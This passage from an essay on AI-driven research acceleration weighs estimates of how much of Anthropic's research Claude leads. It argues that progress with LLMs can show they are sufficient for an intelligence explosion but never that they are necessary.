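The loop's strength can also change. Claude led about 1% of Anthropic's research in March and 26% in August, so an estimate may be out of date within a few months. Chan and colleagues conclude that productivity gains from automation have not reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion but are probably approaching it. Naam's argument reasonably described mid-2026, but it gives little reason to think the loop will stay weak. Whether the loop crosses the threshold depends on the remaining tasks and on r, neither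 of which can be determined from these measurements.

### Why success with LLMs can't show that they are necessary

All the artificial researchers in these records are LLMs. If METR is right about the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, LLMs, together with the company's staff and chips, are enough to speed up progress by a factor of somewhat less than two. If progress later became ten times faster without another invention as important as LLMs, they would be enough for that too. Each such result would weaken the claim that an intelligence explosion requires a new method.

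A research speedup from LLMs, however large, can't show that LLMs are necessary for an intelligence explosion, because Anthropic and OpenAI have no equally capable AI researchers built on another principle to compare LLMs with. Even a full intelligence explosion driven by LLMs would prove only that LLMs are sufficient, just as the first powered aeroplane proved that propellers were enough for flight but not that jets were impossible.

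Even a direct comparison could settle only part of the question. If a laboratory built AI researchers that were not based on LLMs and they sped up its work, that one case would show that LLMs are not necessary for such a speed-up. If they failed to speed it up, the result would count against only that alternative, and perhaps only against an early version of it.
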